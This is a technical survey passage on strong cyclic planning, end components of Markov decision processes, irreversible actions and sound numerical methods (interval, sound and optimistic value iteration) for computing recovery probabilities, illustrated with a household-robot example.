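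*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) defines three kinds of plan. A weak plan has a chance of reaching the goal, and a strong plan is guaranteed to reach it. A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error and may repeat itself, but at every point it can still reach the goal. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso and colleagues, 1999) had already formally defined strong cyclic plans and given an algorithm that finds one whenever one exists. Vardi was a co-author, which linked the work directly to program verification.

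Nau illustrates the difference with a robot that has to get from location 1 to location 4. One plan goes through locations 2 and 3, but the move from 2 to 3 may take the robot to location 5 instead. The plan has no instruction for that case, so it is only a weak plan. Adding an instruction to drive from 5 to 4 makes it a strong plan. A third plan is to drive directly from 1 to 4. The robot may stay at location 1, in which case it tries again, so this plan is strong cyclic.

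Each kind of plan has its own backward search:

| Plan | The search adds a state if some action has | States found in the example | Return is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | an outcome in R | H, W, D, E | possible |
| Strong cyclic | every outcome in C and at least one in R | H, W, D | of probability one |
| Strong | every outcome in R | H | certain |

De Alfaro and colleagues would call a strong plan a "sure" win. Nebel and Mattmüller point out that a strong plan can reach the goal without visiting any state twice, and that some simple tasks have no strong plan. Two examples are breaking a coconut, since a hit may fail to break it, and building a house of cards, since a half-built house may collapse and put the builder back at the start. Both tasks have strong cyclic plans.

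Nebel and Mattmüller find strong cyclic plans with the same double loop as above. Nau's version deletes actions instead of states. It starts with every action in every state and alternates between removing actions that can lead to states no longer covered and removing states with no remaining path to the goal. Once nothing changes, it removes actions that make no progress.

### When a possible outcome never happens

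A strong cyclic plan reaches the goal with probability one only under a fairness assumption. Nebel and Mattmüller assume that every listed outcome of an action has a probability above zero. They add that this rules out treating the environment as an opponent, who could choose the same bad outcome every time. If the robot's fingers are too worn to hold the cup, for example, every attempt to grip it will fail. The algorithm cannot detect this if the transition graph lists success as possible.

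Buffet studies this problem for models in which each probability is known only to lie within some range. An opponent picks the values and can remove an outcome by setting its probability to zero if the ranges allow it. Suppose an action has three outcomes, each with a probability between 0 and 0.6. The opponent can remove any one of them but not two, because the third would then need a probability of 1. Return therefore stays possible if at least two outcomes lead to states from which it is possible.

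In one experiment, a sailing problem with random changes of wind, Buffet estimated the ranges from 1,000 samples of each action in each state. The problem had no true dead ends, because the transition graph allowed return from every state. But some of the ways back were so unlikely that they were of little use, and his planner still got trapped easily in some parts of the model. He had to treat every transition whose lower limit was below 0.01 as one that the opponent could remove.

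### Large planning problems

The double loop is fast relative to the number of states, but a planning problem usually describes its states with variables, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion states. According to Nebel and Mattmüller, finding strong cyclic plans takes, in the worst case, time exponential in the size of the problem's description.

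Cimatti and colleagues address this with symbolic model checking, which represents a large set of states by a compact formula instead of a list. This suits the double loop because each pass operates on whole sets. In their own experiments, their planner, MBP, compared well with the best planners of the time.

Another approach avoids examining most of the states. Nebel and Mattmüller describe a method that treats each action's outcome as something the planner can choose, which turns the task into ordinary path-finding. After finding a path to the goal, it looks for a path from each outcome that the first path left out. If one of those outcomes is a dead end, the method forbids the action that led there and tries again.

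In the machine example, this method starts with a weak plan and has to repair it. The shortest path from W to H uses b or c, so a planner that prefers short paths tries both and finds the dead end at X before it settles on a. This takes little computation in a model with five states. But Mokhtari, Sathya and colleagues (2021) report in *Safe-Planner* that such planners often fail on problems with many misleading plans of this kind. These weak plans are short, so the planner is likely to find one each time it searches, but they cannot be extended to full solutions.

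## End components, 1990 to 1998

The double loop finds the states from which a system can return to a fixed safe set H with probability one. We may also want to know whether the system can undo a particular action, that is, return to the state where it took the action. We can find out by running the double loop once for every state s, with H = {s}. With end components, we can answer this for all states and actions in a single computation. They came from work on a different question, about what a system can keep doing forever.

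### From recurring errors to end components

To check whether a bad schedule can make a program misbehave again and again, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) describe the bad runs with an automaton. This machine reads a run step by step and accepts the run if the automaton enters certain "accepting" states infinitely often. Running the program and the automaton side by side gives a single MDP. The question is then whether any scheduler can visit an accepting state infinitely often with probability above zero.

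One can do so exactly when the system can reach an accepting state that lies in a set D of states with three properties. Every state in D can reach every other without leaving D, D contains at least one transition, and no random transition leads out of D. The scheduler can avoid choices that lead out of D, but it cannot avoid random outcomes that do. The automaton must also be deterministic once it has entered an accepting state. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis show how to convert any automaton of this type to meet this requirement, with an exponential increase in size. They credit this method to Vardi's 1985 paper and a 1986 paper by Vardi and Wolper.

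Courcoubetis and Yannakakis had by then also moved from checking programs to designing policies. In *Markov Decision Processes and Regular Events* (1998), the journal version of a 1990 conference paper, they assign each infinite run a reward that depends on which of several events occur in it. They study when an optimal policy exists and give algorithms that construct one. They call a state controllably recurrent if some policy keeps returning to it forever with probability one. Luca de Alfaro introduced the name "end component" in his 1997 doctoral thesis, for a structure that records both the states and the actions the system may use.

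### Definition and an example

In the form given by Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, an end component consists of a non-empty set T of states and, for each state in T, a non-empty set of chosen actions. It must meet two conditions:

- Every outcome of every chosen action lies in T.
- The chosen actions can lead from every state in T to every other.

A maximal end component (MEC) is one that cannot grow by taking in more states or more actions.

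Suppose a household robot can drive down the stairs but cannot climb them. Its charger is in the kitchen, and there is a pond in the garden.

| State | Action | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | leave | landing 0.9, bedroom 0.1 (the door sticks) |
| Landing | enter | bedroom |
| Landing | rush | bedroom 0.99, hall 0.01 (it falls down the stairs) |
| Landing | descend | hall |
| Hall | wait | hall |
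| Hall | to kitchen | kitchen |
| Hall | go out | garden |
| Kitchen | to hall | hall |
| Garden | come in | hall 0.95, pond 0.05 |
| Pond | stay | pond |

This model has three maximal end components (MECs). The bedroom and the landing upstairs form one, with the actions "leave" and "enter". The hall and the kitchen downstairs form another, with "wait", "to kitchen" and "to hall". The pond forms the third, with "stay". The hall with only the action "wait" is also an end component, but it is not maximal.

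The garden is not in any end component. Its only action can lead to the pond, so any end component containing the garden would also have to contain the pond, but the robot cannot get from the pond back to the garden.

Each state belongs to at most one maximal end component (MEC). If two end components share a state, the union of their states and chosen actions is also an end component, because no chosen action leads outside the union and every state can reach every other through the shared one.

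### A policy can stay in an end component forever

The first main theorem is that once a system is in an end component, some policy keeps it there forever and, with probability one, makes it visit every state and use every action in the component infinitely often.

To prove this, let the policy pick uniformly at random among the chosen actions of the current state. All outcomes of these actions lie in T, so the system never leaves T. The policy is memoryless, so it turns the end component into a finite Markov chain, and every state of this chain has a path to every other. By the block argument for finite chains, the system reaches any given state t with probability one. The same argument applies after each visit to t, so the system visits t infinitely often with probability one.

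On every visit to t, the policy picks each chosen action with the same positive probability, so with probability one it also uses all of them infinitely often.

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis need only one accepting state to recur, and they achieve this with a deterministic policy. They pick a tree of transitions inside D that leads from every other state of D to the accepting state. The policy follows the tree wherever it has a choice, and each random transition follows it with positive probability. If D has n states, any n consecutive steps along the tree must pass through the accepting state. With probability one, such stretches occur infinitely often.

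### Every policy ends up in one

The other main theorem is that, with probability one, the states visited infinitely often and the actions used infinitely often in them form an end component. This holds under any policy, including one that uses the whole history or chooses at random.

Let T be the set of states that an infinite run visits infinitely often. T is not empty, because the model has only finitely many states. Each state in T has finitely many actions, so the run uses at least one of them infinitely often. We need to check whether T and the actions used infinitely often satisfy the two conditions in the definition of an end component.

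For the first condition, suppose that taking action a in state s leads to s′ with probability q > 0, whatever happened before. The probability that the system takes a in s another j times without moving to s′ is at most (1 − q)ʲ, which tends to zero as j grows. Therefore, with probability one, a run that takes a in s infinitely often also visits s′ infinitely often, so s′ is in T. There are finitely many combinations of s, a and s′, so with probability one this holds for all of them at once.

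The second condition holds in every run. After some point, the run uses only the states and actions that it uses infinitely often. For any two states s and t of T, the run visits s after that point and then visits t later. The part of the run between these visits is a path from s to t that uses only these actions.

In the example, suppose the robot goes out whenever it is in the hall. It could alternate between the hall and the garden forever, but such a run has probability zero because the hall and the garden with these actions are not an end component. With probability one, the robot ends up in the pond, after 20 trips on average. If it instead always waits in the hall, it stays in the end component consisting of the hall and that action, and never reaches the kitchen.

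The theorem can also show that something happens under every policy. Baier, Größer and Ciesinski (2009), in *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems*, describe two processes that share a resource only one of them may use at a time. When a process requests the resource, an arbiter lets it in if the other process is idle, and tosses a fair coin if both are waiting. The question is whether a scheduler, which decides which process moves next, can keep process 1 waiting forever.

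It can do so with positive probability only if there is an end component in which process 1 waits in every state. There are three states to consider, since process 2 may be waiting, idle or using the resource:

- If process 2 is waiting too, the only action is the coin toss, which may let process 1 in. This state cannot belong to the end component.
- If process 2 is idle, the scheduler can let process 1 in or have process 2 make a request, after which both are waiting. Both actions lead outside, so this state cannot belong to it either.
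- If process 2 is using the resource, it can only release it and become idle, which rules out the last state.

No such end component exists, so process 1 gets in with probability one under every scheduler.

### Which actions can the system undo?

Together, the theorems imply that an action a in state s belongs to some end component if and only if, after a is taken in s, some policy returns to s with probability one.

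Suppose first that the action a belongs to an end component. Every outcome of a lies in that component, so by the theorem on staying in an end component, some policy then visits s with probability one.

Conversely, suppose that some policy returns to s with probability one after a. If the system repeatedly takes a and follows this policy back to s, it uses a in s infinitely often with probability one. By the theorem on all policies, the states and actions it uses infinitely often form an end component with probability one, so some end component contains a in s.

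Undoing an action a taken in state s is a case of almost-sure recoverability with {s} as the safe set, so the test in the notation of the earlier sections is whether Q(s,a) = 1. The controllably recurrent states of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis are therefore exactly the states that belong to end components.

An action outside all end components is irreversible in this sense, although the system may still return by chance. When the robot goes out into the garden, a path back to the hall always exists and the robot usually returns, but no policy can make its return almost sure.

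The theorem on all policies implies that a system uses an irreversible action only finitely often, with probability one. We can also bound the number of uses. Let r be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever returning to s after taking a there. The probability of taking a in s at least k times is at most rᵏ⁻¹, so the average number of uses is at most

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

The bound is 20 for "go out", where r is 0.95, 100 for "rush", and 1 for "descend". Like the other almost-sure tests, the test for irreversibility depends only on the transition graph. If the chance of falling into the pond were one in a trillion, "go out" would still be irreversible, but the robot could use it a trillion times on average.

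### Undoing an action is different from returning to H

The definition of an end component does not depend on the safe set H, so an irreversible action may still be a good way to return to H. The table compares the two questions for the robot, with H = {kitchen}.

| Action | Highest probability of returning to the same state | Q for return to the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| leave (bedroom) | 1 | 1 |
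| enter (landing) | 1 | 1 |
| rush (landing) | 0.99 | 1 |
| descend (landing) | 0 | 1 |
| wait (hall) | 1 | 1 |
| to kitchen (hall) | 1 | 1 |
| go out (hall) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| to hall (kitchen) | 1 | 1 |
| come in (garden) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| stay (pond) | 1 | 0 |

After "descend", the robot can never return to the landing, but it can reach the kitchen with probability one, so the action is irreversible but almost-surely recoverable. A robot that starts upstairs and refuses every irreversible action never reaches its charger. "Stay" in the pond leaves the robot where it was, so the action is trivially reversible, but it is unrecoverable because the robot can never return to the kitchen.

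There is still a close connection between the two questions. An action in an end component never lowers the return probability, whatever H is. After taking it, the system can go back to s with probability one and then do whatever it would have done from s. So Q(s,a) is at least V(s), and it cannot be higher, because V(s) is already the best the system can do from s. (If s is itself in H, both equal 1.)

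An irreversible action lowers the return probability for at least one choice of H, namely {s}. Reversible actions are therefore exactly those that are harmless for every safe set. This makes the test useful before anyone has decided which states are safe, but it is stricter than necessary once H is known.

V is the same in all states of a MEC, because the system can move from any of them to any other with probability one. In the example, V = 1 upstairs and downstairs, V = 0 in the pond, and V = 0.95 in the garden, which is not in any MEC.

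### Finding the maximal end components

The standard algorithm uses strongly connected components. A strongly connected component of a graph is a largest possible set of states that can all reach one another. An ordinary graph search finds all of them in time proportional to the size of the graph. They are not always end components, because an action may have one outcome inside the set and another outside. The algorithm deletes such actions and then has to split the graph again, because the remaining actions may no longer connect all the states. In outline:

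```
1  keep all states and all actions
2  repeat
3      split the remaining graph into strongly connected components
4      delete every action that has an outcome outside
           the component of the state in which it starts
5      delete every state that has no actions left
6  until a whole round deletes nothing
7  return the remaining components with their actions
```

Line 3 uses the outcomes of all remaining actions. Line 4 removes the actions that could take the system out of its component, counting deleted outcomes as outside it. Line 5 removes states that have no remaining actions. Line 6 starts another round if anything has changed.

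For the household robot, the rounds are as follows:

| Round | Components | Actions deleted | States deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bedroom and landing; hall, kitchen and garden; pond | rush, descend, come in | garden |
| 2 | bedroom and landing; hall and kitchen; pond | go out | none |
| 3 | bedroom and landing; hall and kitchen; pond | none | none |

In round 1 the garden is in the same component as the hall and the kitchen, because the robot can go out and may come back. The algorithm therefore keeps "go out" in that round. It deletes "come in", which can lead to the pond, and then deletes the garden because it has no actions left. In round 2 the algorithm deletes "go out" because it leads to the deleted garden.

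Line 4 has to delete whole actions, not just single outcomes, because the robot can't control which outcome of an action occurs. If line 4 removed only the fall down the stairs from "rush", the action would seem to lead safely to the bedroom, and the algorithm would wrongly include it in the upstairs component.

The algorithm is correct because it preserves every end component of the original model and returns only maximal ones. While an end component is intact, its states can reach one another, so they lie in a single strongly connected component. Its actions have no outcomes outside it, so line 4 never deletes them, and line 5 never deletes its states. When the algorithm stops, each remaining component is strongly connected, every state in it has an action, and no action leads out, so it is an end component. It is also maximal, because any larger end component would also have survived and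 would lie inside the same strongly connected component.

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use an early form of this algorithm in their 1995 paper. Theirs also discards components without an accepting state, and stops as soon as it finds a component from which no random transition leads out. They note that each round takes time proportional to the size of the graph and that there are at most as many rounds as states. With n states and m transitions, the total is at most proportional to n · m, the same as for one run of the double loop with lists of parents. Running the double loop separately for every state would multiply this by n. (Later algorithms, including that of Bansal and Singh, avoid some of the repeated work.)

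### A map of the irreversible steps

Once we know the MECs, we can simplify the model by merging each of them into one state. The merged state keeps only the actions that do not belong to the MEC, and states outside all MECs stay as they are. For the robot, six states and ten actions shrink to four states and four actions:

| State | Action | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Upstairs | rush | upstairs 0.99, downstairs 0.01 |
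| Upstairs | descend | downstairs |
| Downstairs | go out | garden |
| Garden | come in | downstairs 0.95, pond 0.05 |
| Pond | none | – |

Every action that remains in the merged model is irreversible, meaning that the system may be unable to undo it. Between these actions, the system can reach any state in its current maximal end component (MEC) with probability one, so it can take any action that leaves the MEC, whichever state that action starts from.

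The map can contain loops, since the robot can go from downstairs to the garden and back, and a rush usually leaves it upstairs. But the map contains no end components. If it had one, replacing that component's merged states with their original states and actions would give an end component of the original model that included an irreversible action, which is impossible. Therefore, with probability one, any policy makes only finitely many moves on the map and then stays in one MEC forever.

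Merging also preserves the return probability V, because V is the same at every state of a MEC. If a MEC contains a state of H, its merged state counts as part of H, since the system can reach H with probability one from anywhere in the MEC. We can therefore compute V on the smaller model, which avoids the wrong solutions that end components can add to the equations for V.

### Returning to H again and again

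So far, a system has counted as recovered as soon as it reaches H. A robot that has to recharge every day must meet a stronger requirement, which is to reach its charger infinitely often. End components reduce this requirement to reaching a set of states once, because the highest probability of visiting H infinitely often equals the highest probability of reaching a maximal end component (MEC) that contains a state of H.

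Once the system has reached such a MEC, it can visit the state of H infinitely often with probability one, so the probability of repeated return is at least the probability of reaching the MEC. It cannot be higher, because if a run visits a state of H infinitely often, then with probability one all the states it visits infinitely often belong to a single end component. Some MEC contains that end component, so the run has reached such a MEC.

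We can therefore apply all three notions of recoverability to repeated return by replacing H with the set of all states in these MECs and computing V as before. The robot can visit the kitchen infinitely often with probability 1 from upstairs, 0.95 from the garden and 0 from the pond.

The answers for single and repeated return can be opposite. Suppose the robot has to water the garden, so H = {garden}. From the landing, it can reach the garden with probability one by descending and going out. But the garden belongs to no MEC, so the probability of visiting it infinitely often is zero. Each time the robot comes in from the garden, it has a 5 percent chance of ending up in the pond, and no policy can avoid that risk and still return to the garden.

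With a small change, the method also handles requirements that restrict long-run behavior. Suppose the system must visit H infinitely often but may visit a set B of states only finitely often. We delete B and every action that can lead to it, and find the MECs of what is left. Then we put B back and compute the highest probability of reaching any of those MECs that contain a state of H. The system may pass through B on the way, because that adds only finitely many visits.

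Baier and colleagues use the same approach for a broad class of long-run requirements. They express the requirement as a deterministic automaton, run it in parallel with the MDP, and reduce the question to finding the highest probability of reaching a suitable set of states in the combined model.

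## Return above a threshold: equations, errors and bounds, 1990 to 2026

The test for p-recoverability, V(s) ≥ p, depends on the transition probabilities as well as the transition graph. In the variant of the example by Forejt and colleagues without a reset, the safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and restarts with probability 0.6, and the risky one succeeds with probability 0.5. V is 0.75 both at the start and in the choice state that follows it, so both states pass the test for p = 0.749. If the safe procedure instead failed with probability 0.101 and restarted with probability 0.599, the transition graph would be the same, but V would be 0.3/0.401, or about 0.748, and both states would fail the test.

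Proving that V exceeds a threshold also takes more evidence than proving that V is above 0, for which one path to H is enough. Batz, Junges and colleagues (2020) point out in *PrIC3* that showing that a probability exceeds a threshold takes a set of paths, which may contain cycles. In the example, the system succeeds at the first attempt with probability 0.3, at the second with probability 0.6 · 0.3 = 0.18, and so on. The total exceeds 0.7 only when the first six attempts are included.

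### V as the least solution of its equations

V satisfies one equation per state:

- V(s) = 1 if s is in H
- V(s) = 0 if s is a trap state
- V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s,a) · V(s′) otherwise

If x denotes the unknown values, the equations in the example are x(start) = x(choice) and x(choice) = max(0.3 + 0.6 · x(start), 0.5). Their only solution is x(start) = x(choice) = 0.75.

Other models can have several solutions, and V is then the smallest. To prove this, let B(x) be the right-hand sides evaluated at a vector x. Let x₀ be 1 on H and 0 elsewhere, and let xₙ₊₁ = B(xₙ). Then xₙ(s) is the highest probability of reaching H from s within n steps. It is at most V(s) and at least the best policy's probability of reaching H within n steps. That probability tends to V(s) as n grows, so xₙ(s) does too.

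Let y be any vector of probabilities with B(y) ≤ y in every state. Then y must be 1 on H, so x₀ ≤ y. Raising the inputs of B never lowers its outputs, so x₁ = B(x₀) ≤ B(y) ≤ y, and by induction xₙ ≤ y for every n. Therefore V ≤ y. Every solution of the equations satisfies B(y) = y, so V is at most every solution in every state.

The proof uses only B(y) ≤ y, so any vector y with this property is an upper bound on V, a fact that Batz and colleagues cite as Park's lemma. For example, let y be 0.79 in both the start and the choice state. The right-hand sides are 0.79 and 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.79 = 0.774, neither of which is above 0.79. This shows, without computing V, that V is at most 0.79 in both states, so neither is 0.8-recoverable.

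PrIC3 automates the search for such vectors in order to prove that the probability of reaching a set of bad states is at most a given limit under every policy. It builds a sequence of trial vectors, each bounding the probability of reaching a bad state within a given number of steps, and succeeds when two consecutive vectors are equal. With a limit of 0, the task reduces to the ordinary question of whether a bad state is reachable. Batz and colleagues call their first experiments encouraging but say further progress is needed.

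### Exact methods

Park's lemma also explains why linear programming, the minimisation of a weighted sum under linear constraints, can compute V. In verification this method goes back to the work of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis on designing policies, first published in 1990. The programme is:

minimise Σ x(s) over all states s, subject to

- x(s) = 1 if s is in H
- x(s) = 0 if s is a trap state
- x(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s,a) · x(s′) for every other state s and every action a in s

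The constraints are equivalent to B(x) ≤ x, so every vector that meets them is at least V in every state. V meets them too, so V has the smallest sum. In the example, the constraints are x(start) ≥ x(choice), x(choice) ≥ 0.3 + 0.6 · x(start) and x(choice) ≥ 0.5. Combining the first two gives x(choice) ≥ 0.3 + 0.6 · x(choice), so x(choice) ≥ 0.75.

A linear programme can be solved in polynomial time and can give exact answers, but Forejt and colleagues found that it did not scale to their test models, which had 166,000 to 1.9 million states.

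Policy iteration improves a policy instead of a vector. It computes the return probabilities under the current memoryless policy, switches to an action with a higher average return probability in each state that has one, and repeats until nothing improves. Forejt and colleagues demonstrate it on their original example, where the system can reset, and add a "wait" action at the start. The first policy waits, so its return probability from the start is 0. The second moves on and takes the risky procedure, which gives 0.5. The third takes the safe procedure and resets after a failure, which gives 1, so no further improvement is possible.

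The method must switch actions only when the new one is strictly better. At the end, waiting at the start and moving on both have Q = 1, and a policy that switched to waiting on a tie would never return.

### Why value iteration stops too early

Value iteration computes the vectors x₀, x₁, x₂, … from the proof above and stops when the values barely change. It scales better than linear programming but gives only approximate results. Forejt and colleagues run it on the variant without a reset and stop when no value changes by more than 0.001 in a step:

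| Step | Start | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.7176 | 0.7176 |
| 22 | 0.74849 | 0.74849 |
| 23 | 0.74849 | 0.74909 |

The run ends at step 23 with a value of 0.74849 for the start. This is 0.00151 below the true value, although the stopping limit was 0.001. With p = 0.749, the program would wrongly report that the start is not p-recoverable.

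The error is the sum of all the changes still to come, so the size of the last change does not bound it. In the choice state, the last change was 0.0006. The later ones shrink by a factor of 0.6 every two steps and add up to 1.5 times the last one. If the changes shrink more slowly, the sum can be far larger. Suppose each attempt reaches H with probability 0.0001, reaches a trap with probability 0.0001, and otherwise changes nothing. Then V = 0.5, but the first step raises the value from 0 to only 0.0001. This change is below the stopping threshold of 0.001, so value iteration stops after that step and returns 0.0001.

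A smaller limit does not solve the problem, because value iteration will still stop too early on some model with smaller probabilities. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, note that the result can be arbitrarily far off for any limit. Value iteration also fails on the slow repair state D from the first section. Its return probability is 1, but with a limit of 0.001 the iteration would stop at 0.000001. The double loop helps here because it finds all the states with V = 1 from the transition graph, so we can fix their values at 1 before iterating.

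Apart from rounding errors, value iteration never overestimates V. If xₙ(s) ≥ p, then s is p-recoverable, but s may also be p-recoverable when xₙ(s) < p. Underestimating V is conservative when checking recoverability. If H were instead a set of dangerous states, the same error would make the system look safer than it is.

In theory, one can calculate how many steps are enough from the transition probabilities, but Forejt and colleagues doubted that this was practical. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular tools had no sound stopping rule for standard value iteration until about a decade earlier.

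### False solutions

An obvious remedy is to iterate from above as well. Let y₀ be 0 in the trap states and 1 everywhere else, and let yₙ₊₁ = B(yₙ). These values fall but never drop below V. In the example, the value at the start lies between 0.74849 and 0.75091 after 23 steps. This interval contains 0.749, so we know to continue. One more step raises the lower bound to 0.74909, which shows that the value exceeds 0.749.

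But the upper bounds can get stuck. The waiting example, where the only attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, has the equation

x = max(x, 0.5).

Every x from 0.5 to 1 solves the equation. The true value is the smallest solution, 0.5, but iteration from above starts at 1 and stays there.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, give an example in which the system can move between two states forever, or leave from one of them and reach the target with probability 0.5. Each state's upper bound stays at 1 because the other's is 1.

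The lower values approach the highest probability of reaching H, and the upper values approach the highest probability of never entering a trap. These probabilities can differ because a system that waits forever avoids the traps without reaching H. With probability one, a run that reaches neither H nor a trap ends up in an end component, so if there are no end components outside H and the traps, the two probabilities are equal and the bounds meet.

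### Closing in from both sides

The repair is to merge the end components before iterating. Haddad and Monmege, and independently Brázdil and colleagues, turned this into a sound stopping rule in 2014. It goes by the name of interval iteration or bounded value iteration:

1. Find the trap states by searching backward from H, and fix their value at 0.
2. Merge each maximal end component among the remaining states into one state, and fix its value at 1 if it contains a state of H.
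3. Set the lower bound L to 0 and the upper bound U to 1 in all other states.
4. Replace L by B(L) and U by B(U), and repeat.
5. Stop when U − L is small enough. For a threshold test on s, stop as soon as L(s) ≥ p, in which case s passes, or U(s) < p, in which case s fails.

In the waiting example, step 2 removes the waiting action. The equation becomes x = 0.5, and both bounds reach 0.5 after one step.

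After merging, the bounds always converge. The gap between them is at most the highest probability, over all policies, that the system has not yet reached H or a trap. No policy can be certain to avoid both forever, because the states and actions it used would include an end component. If there are n states and the smallest nonzero transition probability is e, every policy therefore reaches H or a trap within n steps with probability at least eⁿ. By the block argument, the gap after k blocks of n steps is at most (1 − eⁿ)ᵏ, which tends to zero.

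Averaging the bounds L and U on V over an action's outcomes gives bounds on Q. An action is permitted if its lower bound is at least p. For an action inside an end component, Q equals V, so Q has the bounds of the merged state.

If V(s) equals p exactly, the bounds may never settle the test. With p = 0.75, the lower bound in the tutorial example approaches 0.75 but never reaches it. The algorithm in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) stops when the gap is small and accepts a state only if every value between L and U passes the comparison, so it would reject the start state. For the same reason, the double loop is a better test for V = 1 than bounds.

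Brázdil and colleagues also avoid building the whole model. Their program simulates runs from the initial state, always taking an action with the highest upper bound, and updates the bounds backward along each run. If a run gets too long, the program looks for end components among the states visited and merges them. They tested it on four benchmark models and averaged the times over 20 executions. On a model of a wireless network with about 5 million states, it took 0.43 seconds with the best of three sampling rules, while PRISM, a widely used model checker, took 82.9 seconds. On one with 26.6 million states, it took 2.41 seconds and PRISM took 250.7.

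These gains depend on the model. On average the program visited about a thousandth of the states, and it could skip the others because they hardly affected the answer. The simplest sampling rule, which follows the model's own probabilities, was sensitive to rare events. On the largest model, it took 67.3 seconds when one parameter made some crucial states hard to reach, and 10.9 seconds otherwise. PRISM used ordinary value iteration in these tests, which does not guarantee precision, but its answers were accurate on all four models.

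### Faster convergence

Interval iteration can be slow when the system takes many steps to reach either the target or a trap. In the model where each attempt reaches H with probability 0.0001 and a trap with probability 0.0001, the gap between the bounds after n steps is 0.9998ⁿ, which takes about 69,000 steps to fall below one in a million.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) speeds this up by keeping track of the probability that the system is still undecided. For a Markov chain, let a(s) be the probability of reaching H from s within k steps, and let b(s) be the probability of having reached neither H nor a trap by then. Suppose u is the highest return probability among the undecided states, and t is a state that has it. After k steps from t, the system has reached H, or entered a trap, or is in an undecided state whose return probability is at most u. So u ≤ a(t) + b(t) · u, which gives

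u ≤ a(t) / (1 − b(t)).

We do not know which state is t, but the largest value of a(s)/(1 − b(s)) over all undecided states is an upper bound on u. By the same argument, the smallest is a lower bound on the lowest return probability. In the tutorial example, suppose the system always uses the safe procedure, and let k = 2. From both the start and the choice state, a = 0.3 and b = 0.6. After two steps, both bounds are therefore 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, the exact answer. In the slow model, one step gives 0.0001/0.0002 = 0.5.

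*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) extends the method to two-player games. It gives an example of a Markov chain on which interval iteration takes 682 steps to reach a precision of one in a million, while sound value iteration takes one step. MDPs are harder because a and b depend on the policy, and the best policy for k steps may not be the best in the long run. End components still prevent convergence unless the algorithm handles them.

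Optimistic value iteration, by Hartmanns and Kaminski (2020), replaces most of the iteration from above with a guess. It iterates from below until the values barely change, guesses a slightly higher vector y, and checks whether B(y) ≤ y. If so, y is an upper bound by Park's lemma. In the tutorial example, a guess of 0.751 for both states passes, since 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.751 = 0.7506 ≤ 0.751. A guess of 0.7495 fails, since it gives 0.7497 > 0.7495, so the algorithm refines its values and guesses again.

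The best method depends on the model. In 2011, Forejt and colleagues timed value iteration on eight problems and found that the number of states was a poor predictor of the running time. A consensus protocol with 166,016 states took 70,681 iterations and 369 seconds, while a wireless network with 1.6 million states took 825 iterations and 2.3 seconds. The Gauss–Seidel method, which uses each new value as soon as it is available, cut the time for the consensus protocol to 190 seconds. Policy iteration was no faster than Gauss–Seidel on any of the eight problems.

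*The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares floating-point and exact implementations of linear programming, policy iteration and the variants of value iteration, using two model checkers and three benchmark sets. It recommends value iteration, particularly the optimistic variant, as "a sensible default", and finds other algorithms preferable in specific settings. The iterative methods generally take exponential time in the worst case, whereas linear programming takes polynomial time, but these worst-case bounds are a poor guide to performance on the benchmarks.

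### Bounds when the probabilities are unknown

Interval iteration can also work with probabilities estimated from samples. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately low estimate of the probability of each observed outcome of an action, so the estimates add up to less than 1. The lower bound assigns the missing probability to a trap, and the upper bound assigns it to H.

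End components are hard to identify from samples. If a robot has waited a thousand times and nothing has changed, waiting may be an end component, or it may have a one-in-a-million chance of moving the robot somewhere else. No finite number of trials settles this unless the learner knows something about the model, such as its smallest transition probability. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore have the learner guess a lower bound on this probability. In stage k, it assumes that no transition probability is below 1/2ᵏ. It then collects enough samples that, if the assumption holds, it finds a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. They prove that, with probability one, all policies from some stage on are optimal. The learner cannot tell when it has reached that stage, because this depends on the unknown probabilities.

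### Answers that a small program can check

Sound algorithms can still give wrong answers because of rounding or programming errors. Computers usually round to the nearest number they can store, which may push a lower bound above the true value. One safeguard is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Kohlen and colleagues proved that an implementation of interval iteration with this rounding is correct, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They found its speed competitive with that of existing tools. They also report an omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration, which causes problems on only 1 of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection.

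An alternative is to check each answer instead of the program that produced it. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, attach a certificate to the answer, a short proof that a simple checker can verify by going through the states one at a time. Their certificates work for every finite MDP, while continuous state spaces need certificates of other kinds. For the three notions of recoverability, they contain the following:

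| Notion | Proof that s passes | Proof that s fails |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | a rank for each state | infinite ranks for s and every state reachable from it |
| Threshold p | a value and a rank for each state | a value for each state |
| Almost-sure | a value and a rank for each state, with value 1 for s | a rank of a different kind for each state |

For positive recoverability, the rank r(s) is an upper bound on the length of a shortest path from s to H. It is 0 in H, and every other state with a finite rank must have an action with at least one outcome of lower rank. Following these outcomes leads to H. A proof of failure gives infinite rank to a set of states outside H that no action can leave.

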